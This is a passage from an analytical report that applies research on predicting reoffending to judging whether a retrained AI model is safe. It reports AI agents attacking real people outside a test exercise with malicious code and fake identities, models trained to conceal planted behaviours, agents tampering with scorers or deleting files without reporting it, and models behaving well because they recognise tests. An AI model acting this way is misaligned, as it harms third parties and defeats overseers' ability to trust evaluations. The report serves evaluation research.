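These steps probably lower the forecast too much. The therapist's report and the change score describe the same months of treatment, so using both counts some of the evidence twice. Five years without an offence are also less informative about a man the board already considered fairly safe. A more sceptical assessor would ignore the report and use the weakest multiplier, 0.938, for each point of improvement. She would forecast 7.7% at release and 4.3% after five offence-free years.

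At the hearing, the board has only the evidence from treatment, which puts Reed's forecast between 6.2% and 7.7%. With a cut-off of 6%, the board would still keep him in prison, where he could not accumulate the offence-free years that would lower his forecast most.

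## Deciding whether a retrained AI system is safe

A developer that retrains an AI model after it misbehaves has much the same problem as Reed's parole board. The model now behaves better, and the developer has to predict whether the improvement will last once people use the model for real work.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well AI models could break into computer systems. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In 10 of the 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI recorded. In the worst case, it tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's software project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. A human rejected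 the code and investigators found no real-world harm, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

Anthropic's newer models do this far less often in tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may be better at recognising a test. Comparing Mythos 5 with its successors is only a rough stand-in for comparing one model before and after retraining, but a retrained model would raise the same question.

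### Three ways to reach a verdict

In expert inspection, specialists probe the system, weigh what they find and judge whether it is safe. In systematic measurement, testers run the system on a fixed set of tests, count its failures and compare the failure rate with a threshold they set in advance. In a structured verdict, the counterpart of structured professional judgment (SPJ), experts must address every item on a fixed list, then use their judgment to decide whether the system is safe.

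Developers and institutes already use versions of all three. Much of the inspection is red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past its safeguards, and hundreds have taken part. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated method at least as good as all of those people together at getting past its safeguards on biological weapons. Anthropic made that comparison itself, and developers of tools for predicting reoffending tend to get better results when they test their own tools than other people do.

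The security startup Gray Swan runs each new model through a fixed set of benchmarks and publishes the failure rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also follows a fixed list of topics, which are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It names the tests OpenAI used to assess whether the model had reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, is closer to SPJ. It describes specific ways the model could cause harm, then reviews the evidence under set headings, such as experience with earlier models, problems in training, the model's ability to keep secrets, the realism of Anthropic's tests, and monitoring. Anthropic uses judgment to reach a conclusion on each group of evidence rather than adding up points.

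### How often inspectors find a planted fault

To test inspectors, researchers need models whose faults they already know. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to investigate. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This is encouraging, but with only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. In another 2025 test, teams that could only converse with the models failed to identify which were deliberately underperforming.

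People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the inspector. They made 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some versions flattered every user. Others favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, or gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The inspector, a small Anthropic model, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it, succeeding if any of them was right.

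The inspector succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations using ordinary conversation alone. Tools that automatically generated many varied prompts helped most, and the best of them raised its success rate to 58.0%. Its success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. On average across the tools, the inspector found 51% of the faults in the easiest group and 22% in the hardest.

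More evidence sometimes made the inspector worse, as it had Dana and colleagues' student interviewers. In one version of the test, the inspector could read summaries of 50 earlier conversations in which another program had probed the model, and its success rate fell to 30.9%. When it read them, it questioned the model only about a third as often, and in half of those investigations it used its questions to test ideas taken from the summaries. It had found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations by conversation alone, but found it in only 37 with the summaries.

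All 56 models had a planted fault, so these results measure only sensitivity and don't show how often the inspector would wrongly flag a sound model. Even with no false alarms, a clean verdict is only modest evidence that a model is sound. Suppose 200 of 1,000 retrained models still have a hidden fault. An inspector who finds 36% of the faults clears 928 models, of which 128 are faulty. This lowers the risk that a model has a fault from 20% before inspection to about 14% if it passes. An inspector who finds 58% of the faults lowers it to 9.5%.

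If releasing a faulty model is 20 times as bad as holding back a sound one, a model should be released only if the risk that it is faulty is below about 5%, and neither inspector gets the risk that low. Human experts or a stronger AI inspector might do better. But planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, because narrow training of this kind leaves an unusually clear trace inside the model.

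### Looking inside the model

A prisoner's thoughts are private, but a developer can examine every number inside an AI model while it runs. Interpretability is the attempt to understand those numbers. If it worked well, inspectors could judge a model without relying on its answers or how it behaves when observed.

Reading or altering a model's internal activity has so far helped inspectors less than one might hope. In AuditBench, five tools that did this raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models trained most strongly not to confess. One tool pushed models towards honesty, but they often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the inspector after false leads.

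Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work. This has proved difficult, so the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Turning a model's internal activity into readable text has gone better, and Anthropic uses such tools in monitors that run while customers use its models. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

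Lindsey's account supports using interpretability to investigate incidents and catch some misbehaviour as it happens, but not to certify a model as safe on the grounds that nothing inside it looks wrong. Interpretability work is still becoming more urgent, because inspectors have relied heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they act. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

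### Counting how often a model cheats

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. Testers run each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeat each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to finish the job. In one case, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

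OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is obvious without a statistical test. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which cheated in 1.1% of runs, is not, since both figures depend on the same 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This is particularly important for a retrained model, whose developer could otherwise train it on the tests it has to pass.

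The tracker opened on 1 December 2026, so nobody can know yet whether its rates predict harm in use. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that they should predict it. In an August 2026 Anthropic study described by InternetUA, models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, which gives the argument some support.

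A failure rate also depends on who counts the failures. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three audits of cheating on cybersecurity tasks. One found cheating in 0.3% of logs and another in 3.4% of successful runs. The third, by Kouremetis, covered 1,518 runs by 22 models under three sets of instructions. When the instructions didn't forbid cheating, 37.1% of the passes involved it. Differences in the models and denominators probably don't explain a gap this wide. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its own counts include only what its review tool detected and may miss some cases.

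The instructions also affect how often models cheat. When Kouremetis told the models in detail what they must not do, and that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. A tester with a threshold of 10% could therefore pass or fail the same models by changing the wording of the instructions. Setting a threshold in advance is of little use unless the testers also decide on the instructions and the definition of a failure beforehand.

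### AISI's replays of its own incident

In October 2026, AISI published a much closer study of one kind of failure, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recreated the moment in July just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They gave the model a summary of its work so far, including up to 16 added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person who had no part in the exercise, and let it continue with simulated tools. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

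With about four of the facts added, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. With all 16 added, it still attacked in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25. Six of the seven models in a wider comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that attacking would cause harm. An inspector who judged these models by interview would have received correct answers about the harm, and might well have concluded that the models would not attack.

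The researchers then wrote 100 new scenarios to find out how common the behaviour was. Each gave the model a hacking exercise with a permitted target and a record of earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Attempted an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
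| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

The two zeros at the bottom mean different things. When Opus 5.5 held back, its written reasoning mostly described an attack as harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, and the model did attack in the replay of the July incident, so it might attack more often wherever attacking is easier. Both models had the same count, so somebody had to read the transcripts to find this difference.

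The size of the improvement also depends on the test. From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, the rate in AISI's scenarios fell from 60% to 0.3%. eWeek reports that in Anthropic's simulations, the share of runs with severely harmful actions fell from about 80% to about 30%. A developer with a threshold of 1% would release Mythos 5.1 based on AISI's figure but not based on Anthropic's.

### When a model recognises the test

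Test awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change how it behaves. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes how test awareness has grown in Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at recognising tests, and Mythos Preview seems to be more test-aware than Opus 4.6.

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two beliefs a model might form, because they bias test results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it expects no one to get hurt, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. If a model realises the testers are checking its conduct, it may behave well for that reason, and the test then understates the danger.

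Both beliefs appeared in the 100 scenarios. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated, so its 32% may be too high. In just 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct. The newer Anthropic models, which rarely or never attacked, considered this much more often. AISI's researchers therefore could not say how much of the fall from 60% came from better training and how much from test awareness.

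Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence when a model describes its surroundings as simulated. In July, Mythos 5 gave that excuse about a real person. OpenAI has found signs of the same belief in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence than a passed one, because a failure shows that the model will misbehave under a belief it may also hold in use, while a pass may depend on a belief it will hold only in tests.

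Testers can try to make their tests more realistic. AISI, for example, has built a tool that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Interpretability offers another approach. Nanda mentions that researchers at Anthropic influenced a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being tested by making a simple adjustment to its internal activity. If such an adjustment reliably suppressed a model's belief that it was being tested and changed nothing else, testers could compare the model's failure rate with and without it. A much higher failure rate with the adjustment would show that the ordinary tests had understated how often the model fails.

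### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a retrained model fails with probability p each time it runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that it gets through n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3 ÷ n when n is large.

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the upper limit on the model's failure rate is about 0.1%. That record is consistent with up to about 1,000 failures in a million uses.

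| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit | Failures that would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 113,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. But a model that fails once in 100,000 uses has a 97% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, and would still fail about ten times in a million uses. Ten failures may be acceptable if each is an embarrassing answer, but not if each is an attack on a hospital's computers.

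Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs, so the upper limit on its attack rate is about 1%. That limit is a little too low, because the 300 runs were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and a model that behaves well in a scenario once will probably do so again. If the repeats added no information, the limit would be 3%, the same as for 100 runs. Testers can therefore learn more from 3,000 different situations than from 30 situations repeated 100 times.

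Test awareness is a bigger problem. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those, but never mistakes real use for a test. Only 300 of its 3,000 clean runs are then evidence about real use, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises to 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. If it recognises every test, no number of clean runs can show the developer how it will behave in real use. The formula can't correct for this, because it assumes that the tests resemble use.

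### Whether the conditions for a formula hold

Formulas tend to predict better than experts when there are few possible outcomes, the relevant facts can be recorded, the formula and the expert have the same information, the future resembles the past, and everyone accepts average accuracy as the standard. Predictions about AI systems meet some of these conditions better than predictions about prisoners do, and others much worse.

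Counting suits the question of whether Mythos 5.1 still attacks people outside an exercise, because the answer is yes or no. Whether the model is safe is a much wider question, and a test covers only the harms its designers thought of. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users extravagantly and encourage impulsive acts. According to *On Optimism for Interpretability*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, testing before release missed the problem and users' reports revealed it. Inspectors can look for faults that nobody has listed. The inspector in AuditBench worked without a list and found between a fifth and three-fifths of the faults, depending on the tools and the models.

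The facts are easier to record for an AI model than for a prisoner. A developer can keep everything the model writes and does, and can run it thousands of times from the same starting point. Repeated runs, which are impossible with a prisoner, show directly whether the model fails in 1% of runs of one kind or in every run of a rarer kind. The weak point is labelling the runs, as the three audits of cheating show.

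Inspectors may have information that a test score lacks, such as the training data, the model's internal activity and its written reasoning. Like an interviewer's rating of a prisoner, each of these can become an item in a formula. For example, testers could require the share of runs in which a model mentions a test to stay below some level before they accept a clean record. They can't yet find the right weight for such an item, because this takes a large set of models with known outcomes.

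Actuarial prediction requires known outcomes from many similar cases, and this is the condition AI systems meet worst. The Static-99R and the VRAG are based on hundreds or thousands of people whose later records researchers could look up. No such table shows what share of AI models with a 1% failure rate went on to cause serious harm, so in this report's terms, systematic measurement of AI is mechanical but not yet actuarial. Models also change quickly, and a table built from last year's might not fit current ones. Gray Swan's four newest reports, for example, all date from one week in November 2026, and such a table might not fit any of the models they cover, which come from two companies.

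Records of later behaviour are hard to turn into rates. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts and classes 121 of them as severe. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the occasions when the agents behaved well. Developers have much fuller records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The search missed a fourth case, which was discovered later. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely, and found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

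That search shows that a developer could build up a table of outcomes. It also shows that some incidents may be missing from the table, as unreported crimes are from criminal records. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's automatic monitor would probably have missed one of the incidents, because the model's reasoning presented its actions as legitimate. Selective labels are also a problem. If developers withhold the models that look worst, no one will learn how those models would have behaved in use, though developers, unlike a parole board, can keep testing the ones they withhold.

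Average accuracy is a poor standard when one failure can outweigh all the others. A model that gives 10,000 slightly wrong answers may do less harm than one that attacks a single company. A developer can set a separate threshold for each kind of harm, just as a legislature could set separate cut-offs for burglary and murder. But for the gravest harms, the number of tests needed soon becomes impractical, as the table of clean runs shows.

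Inspectors face most of these problems too. They have seen few retrained models whose later conduct they know, and their experience comes from older models. A model may also recognise their probing as a test. A few days of conversation can't give them an upper limit on how often a rare failure happens. Tools for looking inside a model might one day avoid test awareness, but for now they find fewer planted faults than well-chosen prompts do.

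### How far the offender research applies

Research on predicting reoffending may apply to retrained AI systems because most explanations for the weakness of clinical judgment concern the person making the forecast. Experts weigh the same facts differently on different days, respond to vivid details, neglect base rates and rarely learn how their forecasts turned out. These problems don't depend on whether they are judging an offender or a language model. Evaluators in both fields also face similar pressures. Forensic experts' scores leaned towards the side that hired them, and an AI company's own staff often judge whether its product is ready to sell.

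Anthropic and AISI interpret the newer models' results differently. Anthropic credits better training, an interpretation that favors the company because it did the training. This is consistent with allegiance but doesn't prove it, since the evidence fits both interpretations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also includes a finding unfavorable to the company's product, reporting that Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs.

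The argument against applying the offender research to AI systems is that it compared experts with a particular kind of formula. Those formulas worked because they had tables linking scores to reoffending rates and relied on facts such as age and past convictions, which a prisoner cannot change for a hearing. AI tests have no such tables, and they score present behaviour, which may change with the setting. In this respect, a clean test record is more like good conduct in a treatment programme, which predicted little, than like a low Static-99R score.

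An AI inspector's job also differs from that of a psychologist predicting reoffending. The psychologist forecasts a familiar outcome, such as a new conviction, from facts that researchers have studied for decades. The inspector may be looking for a kind of failure that no one has seen before, and Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions like that. So although the research gives good reason to distrust an inspector's confidence that retraining has made a model safe, it gives much less reason to think that today's test scores can replace the inspector.

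### The best case for each option

Systematic measurement works best on the fault that led to the retraining. The developer knows what went wrong, so it can write hundreds of varied situations in which the fault might recur and run both the old and new models on them. If the old model fails in 60% of the runs and the new one in none, the model's behavior in those situations has changed. An outside body should keep the test items, as Gray Swan does, and set the pass threshold before it sees any results. Otherwise the developer will be tempted to decide afterwards that a 2% failure rate was low enough.

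Inspection is most valuable for finding new faults and for checking whether a test result means what it appears to mean. Reading GPT-5.5's transcripts served the second purpose. Evidence that a model held back only for practical reasons, or because it recognised the test, resembles Meehl's broken leg because it is specific, checkable and missing from the score. Probation officers' forecasts generally got worse when they raised people's risk levels, and AI inspectors who overrule clean scores might do no better. But a mistaken override here delays a product rather than keeping a person in prison, so it makes sense to tolerate more such mistakes.

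Basing the verdict on a list of questions makes it harder to overlook an awkward one. The list could ask which harms the tests covered, how many different situations they included, who defined a failure, how often the model recognised a test, what inspectors looked for and failed to find, and what monitoring would catch after release. An expert impressed by 3,000 clean runs would then have to record that in most of them the model mentioned being tested. SPJ's record suggests that such a list improves on unaided judgment. But researchers mostly tested the HCR-20's total and seldom tested the reasoning that was supposed to improve on it. AI developers could likewise publish long structured reports for years without learning whether their verdicts are any good.

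To test inspectors' judgment, they would have to record forecasts that someone can check. An inspector could give a 5% probability that monitoring will detect at least one unauthorised attack in the model's first million uses, rather than call the model "acceptably safe", which is too vague to check. A body independent of the developer would record the forecast before release, check the outcome and calculate the inspector's Brier score. It could also score a simple formula on the same models, such as one that forecasts the rate at which earlier retrained models failed.

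Comparing predictions is difficult because there are so few models. Suppose one model in ten fails. An inspector who gave each model a 5% chance of failing would have an average penalty of 0.0925, and a forecaster who gave each one 10%, the true base rate, would have 0.09. Ten releases can't show which of them predicts better.

Planted faults would give faster feedback. An examiner could mix AuditBench's 56 faulty models with 56 sound ones and ask each inspector for the probability that each model has a fault. The results would show how often inspectors miss faults, how often they wrongly flag sound models, and whether 20% of the models they give a 20% chance of a fault actually have one. The margin of error on the detection rate would be about 13 percentage points, which is small enough to tell a good inspector from a poor one. Skill at finding planted faults might not carry over to accidental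 ones, and this would remain uncertain until enough inspectors also had a record on released models.
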